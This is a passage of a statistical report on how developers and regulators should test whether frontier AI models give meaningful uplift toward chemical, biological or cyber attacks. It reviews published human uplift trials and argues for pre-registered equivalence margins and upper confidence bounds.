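*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the main trials since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In a RAND trial from 2024, 15 teams planned a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and some without. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

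A trial of 15 teams can rule out only large gains. If RAND had split its teams as evenly as possible and both groups had averaged the same score, the upper bound on the gain would still have been about 0.85 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a gain of that size would multiply the number of people above a dangerous score by more than five.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. On their first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The 90% interval for this 40-point difference is about −9 to +70 points, so the result is compatible with anything from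 a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where each participant gets stuck and how the model helps. This is a good way to learn how uplift happens, and it suits a study of ten people. But a developer who claims that the uplift is small still needs an upper bound on it, and greater variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants.

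### Anthropic's threshold of twice the internet-only score

Anthropic has run separate trials with novices and with experts, and the results are easy to confuse because both are given as ratios. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people in the novice trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to a model.

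Gupta and colleagues report that novices using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and novices using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the uplift found in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

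The expert trial, which Anthropic calls the "ASL-4 virology uplift trial", concerns a higher level of danger. ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards above the one that applied to Opus 4. Reportedly, experts with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as experts with only the internet, experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, and the threshold was 2. The novice result of 2.53 for Opus 4 doesn't contradict the expert result of 1.82, and shouldn't be compared with the threshold of 2, because the two trials used different people and tasks.

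The true ratio may not be below the threshold even though the estimate, 1.97, is. Suppose each group had 10 people, the internet-only group averaged 30 points out of 100, and both groups had a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Observed ratio | 90% interval under these assumptions | Shown to be below 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.30 to 1.96 | Yes |
| 1.82 | 1.49 to 2.22 | No |
| 1.97 | 1.62 to 2.39 | No |

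With the same spread of scores, each group would need about 1,650 people for an observed ratio of 1.97 to show that the true ratio is below 2.

Comparing only the estimate with the threshold of 2 would also wrongly pass a model whose true ratio is exactly 2 in about half of all trials, however many people take part. A non-superiority test would wrongly pass the same model about 5% of the time.

A ratio of scores also has a maximum. If experts with only the internet average more than 50 points out of 100, even perfect scores from the group using the model can't reach a ratio of 2. A stronger control group or an easier rubric could therefore keep every future model below a threshold of 2. The organisers can avoid this by stating the threshold in points once they have a reliable estimate of the control group's average.

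Doubling a rubric score need not double the chance that a protocol works, either. Later results from Anthropic's virology trial are available as counts of "critical failures", errors serious enough to ruin a protocol. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, gives these averages:

| Model | Average critical failures per protocol | Chance of a protocol with none, if failures occur independently |
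|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1.4% |

The last column is calculated from the averages in *RSP Evaluations*, and real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols. But it illustrates why a margin on the average could mislead. Under the calculation's assumption, reducing the average from 5.6 failures to 4.3, a drop of about a quarter, makes a flawless protocol nearly four times as likely. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol, but that alone is weak reassurance, because a group of ten would produce none about 87% of the time if the true chance was 1.4%.

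Opus 4.6 had more failures than the older Opus 4.5. It may have been worse at this task, but the difference could also come from chance or from which experts took part. In that case, a difference of one full failure in either direction is within the noise of these trials, and the improvement with Mythos Preview is not much larger than that.

Anthropic kept Opus 4.5 at its existing level of safeguards. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that this was a "non-trivial decision" and that the company was prioritizing preparations for ASL-4. A company that took 1.97 as proof of being below 2 would probably have been less cautious.

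### Amazon's threshold of a tenth of the scale

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set a threshold in advance and added a significance test. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science, who wrote plans for fictional CBRN attacks. In each of the four domains, the participants formed three groups of about 45:

- One group planned without the model and then went home.
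- One group planned without the model and returned on another day to revise their plans with it.
- One group had the model from the start.

Experts then scored every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated the chance of success as a percentage.

The trial measured two kinds of uplift. For help with creating a plan, Gupta and colleagues compared the group that had the model from the start with the roughly 90 people who had first planned without it. For help with revising a plan, they compared people's revised plans with their own originals. To count as "material uplift", a gain on a measure had to meet two requirements in both comparisons:

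- It was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for multiple tests.
- It was at least 10% of the scale's range, which is 1 point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimate of success.

Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the problem, retested the model with the same rule, and found that it no longer exceeded the threshold.

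The rule is reasonable for someone who wants strong evidence before announcing that a model is dangerous. But a developer can't use it to show that a model is safe, because noise makes a finding of no uplift more likely. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 45 people have the model and 90 don't, and the observed gain is 0.5 points. That gain is not statistically significant and is half the threshold, so it doesn't count as material uplift under the rule. But its upper bound is about 1.1 points, so the true gain could still be as large as the threshold.

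A smaller trial would make the problem worse. The next table covers only the comparison for creating a plan, and assumes the same spread of scores and a correction for 20 tests.

| People with the model | People without it | Chance that the rule misses a true gain of 1.5 points | Largest observed gain that would show the true gain is below 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 86% | −0.3 |
| 45 | 90 | 14% | +0.4 |
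| 450 | 900 | Under 0.01% | +0.8 |

The significance requirement and the correction for multiple tests both reduce false alarms but make real gains easier to miss. The retest after Amazon's changes has the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and the model would probably have passed a small retest whether or not the changes had worked.

Requiring both comparisons to show uplift has a similar effect. An attacker who gets a lot of help revising a plan doesn't also need help writing the first draft. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for creating and revising. Under their rule, that pattern can't count as material uplift, however large the gain.

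But two features of the trial make the model more likely to exceed the threshold. The model has many chances to do so, because a gain on any one of the many measures is enough. And nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gain from revising includes whatever people would have achieved with four more hours of work. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra time.

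Unlike a margin in standard deviations, a margin of a tenth of the range doesn't widen when marking is careless or the group of participants is more mixed. But it isn't based on any estimate of harm. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 1 point equals the conventional margin of half a standard deviation, and a gain of that size nearly tripled the number of capable attackers in the earlier example.

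For the percentage scales, a tenth of the range is harder to defend. If experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2% for plans written without the model and 10% for plans written with it, the model would have made success five times as likely, but the 8-point gain would still fall short of the 10-point threshold. In the same study, Gupta and colleagues looked at how often real plots had succeeded to decide whether plans were reliable enough to be worrying, and set the bar for mass casualties at 2% to 4%, depending on the weapon. The 10-point threshold for a material gain is at least two and a half times that bar.

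For the other three domains, the published verdict is "no material uplift". To support a claim of little uplift, Amazon would have to calculate an upper bound for each measure and show that every bound is below the margin for that measure.

### A laboratory trial with very few successes

The largest trial of physical laboratory work is the 153-participant trial that CSIS cited. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

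Four of the 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an uplift, so they set no equivalence margin. They cautioned that so few successes limit what the result can show, but readers can use the counts to work out which differences it excludes.

With so few successes, the usual normal approximation is unreliable. It gives an upper bound of 4.9 percentage points for the increase. Score methods, which calculate the chance variation from success rates consistent with the increase being tested, work better with small numbers and give 5.4 points. For the ratio of the two success rates, a score method gives an upper bound of 2.2. (With 95% intervals, the method gives the same upper limit of 2.62 that Hong and colleagues published.)

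| Possible margin for completing the core tasks | Does the trial show that the uplift is smaller? |
|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | No, but only just |
| A doubling | No, but only just |
| A factor of 1.5 | No |

The verdict therefore depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or relative terms, as it did in the heart-drug trial described earlier. At a baseline of 6.6%, a rise of 8 points would more than double the number of people who succeed, so this trial offers little reassurance to an evaluator who tolerates only a small relative increase.

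Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The trial's result clearly excludes the 15-point rise that the forecasters expected. But their figures give a ratio of 2.25, which is barely above the upper bound on the ratio, and the planned rates give 2.15, which is below it. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the evidence that they were wrong about the models' relative benefit is much weaker.

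A margin in points also becomes easier to meet as the task gets harder. If nobody in either group had succeeded, the upper bound would have been about 3.8 points and the trial would have met the 5-point margin, but only because the task was too hard to show a difference between the groups.

Results on the easier parts of the work suggest that the models did help. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The 90% interval for the difference, again with a score method, runs from about 1 to 26 percentage points. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. But a developer could hardly cite the trial as proof of no uplift when the interval for the task with the most successes includes a gain of 26 points.

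To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that access to AI makes success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The estimate is also for a single task, and if AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. The model's estimate for the three core tasks is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and both intervals include a doubling.

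One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. That is a fair response to a surprising result, even for someone who doesn't believe the uplift is zero. The post gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. If that became a margin, a model could more than triple the success rate, from 6.6% to just under 21.6%, and still count as adding no meaningful uplift.

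### A large effect on a computer and a small one in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had attempted four of the task sets with only the internet, and novices with the models beat them on three.

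Even the bottom of the interval is above a doubling, so the effect is clearly large without a threshold. Its exact size is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues say that the largest improvement on any one task set was about fourfold, which is hard to reconcile with an overall ratio of 4.16. One possible explanation is that the overall figure is an odds ratio, in which case accuracy rose by less than 4.16 times.

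The design was also looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without the models, in a fixed order. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually completed one task each. A few participants found some of the questions online. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the whole effect, but they mean the estimate is not reliable to two decimal places.

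Chance probably does not explain the gap between the two trials' uplift estimates. The computer-based ratio is about five times the laboratory ratio of 0.79, and the 95% interval for that multiple runs from roughly 1.5 to 19. The trials used overlapping sets of models, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks and from how people used the models. Laboratory work needs manual skill, and participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models' help.

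Together, the trials support the earlier warning against assuming that gains on paper carry over fully to the laboratory, but they don't rule out some carryover. A rough calculation shows how uncertain the amount is. On a logarithmic scale, the laboratory estimate of 1.42 for a typical task is about a quarter of the computer-based estimate of 4.16. If that relationship held for other models, a regulator who tolerated a factor of 1.1 in the laboratory could let computer-based accuracy rise by a factor of about 1.5. At the top of the laboratory interval, 2.62, the fraction is two thirds, and the permitted factor falls to about 1.15.

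This calculation combines results from two different groups of people doing different tasks as if they came from one experiment, and it leaves out the error in the figure of 4.16. Still, few other methods base the slope between a test and real success on measurements instead of guesses. Giving the same participants both kinds of task would be better.

The laboratory result is also dated. Four leading models came out during the eight-week trial, according to METR, and the newest model participants could use was Claude Opus 4.1. People may also learn to use models better, or developers may build tools that make models easier to use in a laboratory. A claim about a later model would need its own evidence that the laboratory uplift is still small.

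### Designing a trial that could show little uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 recommendations for trials like these. It recommends stating before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice, and advises against taking that number from Cohen's labels without a reason specific to the field. It also recommends considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect, and stating in the abstract whether a trial aims to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. If Hong and colleagues had been able to follow this advice with a margin of 8 points, they could have reported equivalence on the core tasks as well as the lack of a significant difference.

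The margin determines how many people the trial needs. These estimates assume that the model adds nothing and that the trial has an 80% chance of showing this. They use the 6.6% success rate of the laboratory trial's internet-only group.

| Margin | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | About 120 |
| 5 percentage points | About 300 |
| A doubling | About 370 |
| A factor of 1.5 | About 1,100 |
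| A factor of 1.1 | About 19,000 |

According to METR, the trial with 153 participants cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so doubling the number of participants wouldn't double the total. But no one will put 38,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, so a trial that counts complete successes can't confirm that a model stays within a regulator's limit of a factor of 1.1 in a rare outcome.

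Trials need far fewer participants when they measure easier steps. If half the control group completes a step, about 75 people per group are enough to rule out a factor of 1.5, and about 1,400 to rule out a factor of 1.1. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting the work into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. This produces more data on the later steps and shows where the model helps. The evaluator then has to set a stricter margin for each step, because small gains multiply across the sequence.

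*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. This advice suits a trial that looks for an effect better than one that tries to exclude it. The stricter threshold protects the public from exaggerated claims that AI is useful, but in a safety trial it would make real uplift easier to miss. The laboratory trial had a planned power of 90% to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. With a two-sided threshold of 0.005 and the same number of people, its power would have been about 54%. To support a claim of little uplift, a trial should instead apply the stricter error rate to the upper bound on uplift, which makes the claim harder to support.

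People who drop out or ignore their instructions cause a similar problem. The guidelines recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the model. This prevents the groups from becoming unbalanced, but it also makes their results look more alike. If a fifth of the people with access never use the model, the measured uplift shrinks by about a fifth, and a gain of 9 points can fall below a margin of 8.

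In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not completing the tasks. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the gap between the groups' success rates at growing cells was 17 percentage points, compared with 13.5 among all participants. The 17-point figure could be biased, because the people who stayed may differ between the groups. A developer should therefore run both analyses and claim little uplift only if the upper bound on uplift is below the margin in each.

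## Fixing the margin in advance and deciding from the result

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues meets a margin of 8 percentage points and narrowly misses one of 5. Anyone judging now whether it showed "little uplift" has to choose between these margins already knowing the results, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer 8. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing down the margin, and every other decision that could change the verdict, before testing.

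### What to write down before testing

Suppose a developer wants to claim that version 2 of its model is no more capable of computer attacks than version 1. An invented plan might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With refusals removed and the same tools, version 2 is no more capable than version 1 on either of two tests |
| Baseline | Version 1, rerun with current software |
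| Tests | 1,500 questions about software flaws and 400 attacks on simulated networks, with both models attempting every item once |
| Tolerable increase | 25% more successful attacks |
| Margin for the questions | 3 percentage points, because experts estimate that a 10-point gain doubles the chance of a successful attack |
| Margin for the simulated attacks | A ratio of 1.25, because successes are rare and the limit on harm is also a ratio |
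| Significance level | 5%, one-sided |
| Exclusions | Drop items found in either model's training data, rerun software crashes, and count unreadable answers as failures |
| If both tests pass | Keep the current safeguards |
| If either gain is above its margin | Carry out a full risk assessment before release |
| If the result is inconclusive | Treat version 2 as more capable until a larger test settles the question |

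The 3-point margin comes from the formula used earlier: 10 × ln(1.25) / ln(2) ≈ 3.2, rounded down.

The rules for excluding answers need as much care as the margin, because a developer who chooses which answers to discard after the test can change the measured difference between the models. The developer also needs to plan in advance what to do if the result is inconclusive. Otherwise people will make that decision with a launch date approaching.

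The plan should also name the test that decides the claim. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* describes a procedure in which researchers run an ordinary significance test first, and an equivalence test only if they find no significant difference. That order may suit researchers who mainly want to know whether an effect exists. But a large safety evaluation could find a significant gain of 1 point, and researchers following this procedure would stop without comparing that gain with a margin of 3 points.

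The developer should not choose the margin alone, because it benefits from a wide one. If a regulator sets the tolerable increase and experts estimate the slope, as suggested earlier, the developer only does the arithmetic. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. It lists among these assumptions that the proxy task is a good measure of the dangerous one. The experts' estimate in the example, that 10 points doubles the chance of success, depends on this assumption.

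Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions, and they think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. A milder rule seems enough for a comparison with a baseline. Under that rule, a developer that can't defend its margin couldn't claim that the new model is no more capable, and would have to assess the model directly.

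Readers also need to know that the plan came before the results. A developer can publish the plan or give a dated copy to a regulator. If the plan contains sensitive details, the developer can instead publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the plan that changes if anyone alters a word. Reviewers who later receive the plan can check it against the hash. A hash doesn't stop a developer from preparing several plans and revealing the one that suits the results, or from running the tests privately first. An outside body could prevent both by registering every plan and releasing the test items only after the developer has filed one.

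### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It deals with how clearly a developer reports an evaluation, not with how good the evaluation is. Its summary checklist covers much of the plan above:

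| Part of the plan | Closest item in the STREAM checklist |
|---|---|
| Claim | The threat, the overall conclusion and how the evidence supports it |
| Baseline | Human performance, or another comparison point with an explanation |
| Versions and safeguards | The exact model version, active safeguards and methods of elicitation |
| Size of the test | The number of items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
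| Margin and its reason | Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, if any |
| Exclusions | None |
| Advance specification | What would falsify the conclusions, and whether the developer pre-registered it |
| Action for each verdict | None |

No item mentions an equivalence margin. A developer could satisfy the item on ruling out a capability by naming a reassuring score, without saying how far above the baseline a model may score. It could also satisfy the item on pre-registration by admitting that it pre-registered nothing. One more question would fix most of this problem: what is the largest increase over the baseline that counts as no meaningful increase, why, and when did the developer decide this?

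McCaslin and colleagues offer a good way to handle details too sensitive to publish. The developer gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for a margin whose justification reveals which step of an attack is hardest.

### A margin chosen after seeing the data

The 5% limit on false claims of equivalence, which Lakens describes as a long-run error rate, relies on a margin that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose a gain of 3 points over the baseline matters, and a new model's true gain is exactly 3. This model and the baseline attempt the same 1,000 items, and their results differ on 14% of them.

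| Margin | Chance that the new model passes |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% |
| 5 points | 52% |
| 8 points | Over 99% |

A developer who can choose among these margins after seeing the scores will almost always find one that its model passes. If the developer can choose any number, it can set the margin just above the upper bound, so that every model passes.

Choosing the margin after seeing the result doesn't change the upper bound, but it undermines the claim that any difference below the margin is negligible, because the developer may have based that claim on the result itself. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, work through hypothetical cases of this kind and review clinical trials with similar problems. They sympathise with the difficulty of choosing a margin in advance, since too small a margin gives the test little power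 and too large a margin makes the claim meaningless.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) shows how much a small change in the margin can matter. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with five related routing designs and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Five of the 10 pairs of designs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02. All 10 did with a margin of 0.03, and this became the main result.

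They justify the 0.03 margin with results from the same experiments. It is larger than the 0.013 difference between two training runs of one design and slightly smaller than the 0.033 advantage of a different kind of router, which they included to check that their test could detect a real difference. They don't say when they chose the margin.

For the two designs furthest apart, the 90% interval reaches 0.030, which is exactly the margin. Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the analysis using two methods that allow for similarities between neighbouring batches of text. One method gives an interval that reaches 0.031, outside the margin, but they still list the pair as equivalent.

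They also report that all 10 pairs pass at a margin of 0.05. But the interval for the better router's advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, so that router would count as equivalent at 0.05 too. The finding that five designs are interchangeable and one router is better therefore holds only for margins from about 0.031 to 0.041. Ternovtsii and Bilak published the intervals and tried several margins, which is more than most papers do, so readers can work this out themselves.

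In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) were more open about setting a margin late. They altered models' internal activations to make unsafe use of software tools more or less likely, and compared two methods for choosing the alteration. After seeing the main results, they tested a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer had suggested, and all five comparisons passed. They label this analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established that a difference of 7 points was negligible.

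This caution was justified because in one model, Ministral-3-8B, both methods changed the rate of unsafe actions by only about 6 or 7 points. A method with no effect would therefore have been within the margin of either of them.

A margin chosen after the results are known can still settle a question if every reasonable margin gives the same verdict. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 null results that a cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project counted a replication as successful if its result was also non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion. Pawel and colleagues instead used an equivalence margin of 0.74 standard deviations. They conceded that margins set afterwards are controversial, and repeated the analysis over a range of margins. At every margin up to 1 standard deviation, fewer than half of the replications succeeded, and matching the original 11 required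 a margin above 2, so any realistic margin leads to the same conclusion.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

A developer that has not set a margin can report the smallest one that would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) does this in a study of whether language models can tell when their internal computation has been altered. Ferrara altered a model's activations in some runs but not others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The study's measure is the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

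Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 50.07%, an advantage of 0.07 percentage points over guessing. The smallest margin at which both of the two one-sided tests would pass is:

smallest margin = observed advantage + 1.645 × standard error

The data rule out an advantage of 0.11 points at the 5% level and 0.125 points at the 1% level, but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). In a non-superiority test, the smallest margin the data support is the upper confidence bound on the advantage, so readers can apply their own margin if the developer publishes that bound.

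This method still requires someone to judge whether 0.11 points is small. Ferrara argues that an advantage of a tenth of a point would put one more case in a thousand in the right order, which no monitoring scheme could use, and few people would disagree. The upper bound of 12.1 points from the first example in this report is much harder to dismiss.

Ferrara's bound is also less general than it looks. The study covered eight models, but the 11,216 pairs come from two of them, about two thirds from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model answered "no change" in essentially every readable trial. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% with no variation, so the interval is narrow partly because the answers hardly varied. The bound also applies only to the yes-or-no answers. The confidence Qwen attached to them did separate altered runs from unaltered ones, with a score of 64.7%.

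One scoring decision matters even more. Ferrara dropped a pair if either answer was unreadable. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change would have moved the estimate from +0.0039 to −0.1217 (on a different scale, d′), reversing its sign and shifting it by 32 times its original size. The standard error doesn't include that uncertainty, so a plan has to fix in advance how to treat unreadable answers.

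The test was sensitive enough. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report such alterations, and the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

### Claims over many benchmarks

A developer may want to claim that a new model is no more capable on any of ten benchmarks. The EU's Code has a similar condition, that all scores be no higher than the reference model's. Researchers running ten tests usually demand stronger evidence from each, because each test adds a chance of a false claim. A developer that makes the claim only if every benchmark passes doesn't need this correction. If the claim is false, the true gain on at least one benchmark has reached the margin. That benchmark passes at most 5% of the time, so all ten can't pass together more often than that.

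A developer needs the correction to make a separate claim about each benchmark that passes. If all ten true gains equal the margin and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Bonás and colleagues wanted to make five such claims, so they tested each at the 1% level instead of 5%.

Requiring every benchmark to pass makes a true claim much harder to support. With independent tests that each have 80% power, the chance that they all pass falls quickly:

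| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass with 80% power each | Power each needs for an 80% chance that all pass | Items needed per benchmark, compared with a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 51% | 92.8% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 2.2 times |
| 20 | 1% | 98.9% | 2.5 times |

A developer that planned each of ten benchmarks in the usual way would fail to support a true claim about nine times in ten. It can avoid this by making each benchmark a little more than twice as large, which is practical when items are easy to produce. When they are hard to produce, averaging the ten differences looks attractive.

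Suppose each of ten benchmarks has 500 paired items, a discordance rate of 14% and a margin of 3 points. If the two models are equally capable, each benchmark has a 56% chance of passing, and all ten pass 0.3% of the time. The average difference across the ten benchmarks would meet the same 3-point margin more than 99.9% of the time.

But an average can hide a dangerous gain on one benchmark, as the earlier example with five showed, and adding benchmarks makes this worse. If the new model gains 12 points on one of the ten and nothing on the other nine, its average gain is 1.2 points and it still passes about 96% of the time. Even a gain of 29 points on one benchmark would leave the true average below 3 points.

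A single summary measure can also give a different result from more specific tests. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared three of their routing designs on three question-answering benchmarks. Only 1 of the 9 comparisons supported equivalence with a margin of 2 points, and the design with the best loss scored worst on two of the benchmarks. Ternovtsii and Bilak advise caution about the scores because the models were small and performed close to guessing, but equivalence in loss still didn't establish equivalence on the benchmarks.

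A sensible plan would average only benchmarks that measure the same skill, and require the model to pass separately on each skill that could remove an obstacle for an attacker. With three such skills instead of ten benchmarks, the tests only need to be modestly larger. The developer has to group the benchmarks before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could hide a large gain by averaging it with nine small ones.

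### What to do when the result is inconclusive

Many honest evaluations will end with the margin inside the interval. The developer then has to act without knowing whether the increase matters. It can mistakenly treat a more capable model as harmless, or delay or restrict a harmless one. The right action depends on how much worse the first mistake is than the second.

Suppose that wrongly treating the model as harmless costs L times as much as restricting it unnecessarily, and that P is the probability that the increase exceeds the margin. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

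P > 1 / (1 + L)

The developer should restrict the model when P is above 33% if L is 2, or above 5% if L is 19.

A non-superiority test doesn't give P, because it starts from a true increase and calculates how likely the data are. A Bayesian analysis works in the other direction. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely each size of increase seemed before the test, and updates it with the data. Take the two models that solved 40% and 44% of 200 separate items each, with a margin of 8 points:

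| Prior belief about the gain | Probability that the gain exceeds 8 points |
|---|---|
| Every size equally likely | 21% |
| About 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3 | 2% |
| About 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 | 38% |

The answer is easier to act on than "inconclusive", but with the same data it ranges from 2% to 38% depending on the prior. A developer who chooses the prior after seeing the scores can influence the result, just as one who chooses the margin late can. The plan should therefore include the prior and a reason for it, such as the size of the gains in earlier releases, and readers should see the result for more than one prior.

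If every size of increase is equally likely beforehand, P is almost the same as the p-value from the non-superiority test. The significance level can therefore be chosen roughly from how much worse a false pass is than an unnecessary restriction. Passing a model at the 5% level means that P is below about 5%, which is the right cut-off if a false pass is 19 times as bad. The last column of the next table assumes a discordance rate of 14%, a margin of 2 points and 80% power.

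| Significance level | How many times as costly a false pass would be | Paired items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2,164 |
| 2.5% | 39 | 2,747 |
| 1% | 99 | 3,513 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 5,411 |

For a catastrophic risk, a 5% error rate looks lenient. Lowering it to 1% takes about 60% more items, which is manageable when items are easy to add. In a human trial, a similar increase in sample size could be impractical. The developer should then expect more inconclusive results and have a cautious response ready.

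AI companies have made cautious decisions of this kind about fixed danger levels. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks they were meant for. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

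In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level. A company that had treated the inconclusive result as evidence of safety would have spent those weeks with weaker controls, though one case can't show how often such doubts are justified.

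These decisions concern fixed levels of danger rather than an increase over a baseline, but a developer can treat an inconclusive comparison the same way. However, if the extra safeguards are cheaper than a good evaluation, the developer may apply them and never find out how capable the model is.

"Cannot rule out" is also uninformative without numbers, because a test with ten items can't rule out much. A developer should add the upper bound and the level it was trying to exclude. Readers can then tell a model that came close to that level from one that the developer barely tested.

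### A complete judgement

The developer whose plan opened this section now has its results. The upper bound for each test is the observed gain plus 1.645 × √(discordance rate / number of items).

| | Questions about software flaws | Simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paired items | 1,500 | 400 |
| Version 1 | 42.0% | 8.0% |
| Version 2 | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| Discordance rate | 12% | 7% |
| Observed gain | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
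| Upper bound | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Margin | 3 points | 2 points (a ratio of 1.25) |
| Verdict | Shown to be no more capable | Inconclusive |

The questions pass, and would also pass at the 2.5% level, where the upper bound is 2.9 points, but not at the 1% level, where it is 3.2. A regulator who considers a false pass 99 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction should therefore have asked for a larger test.

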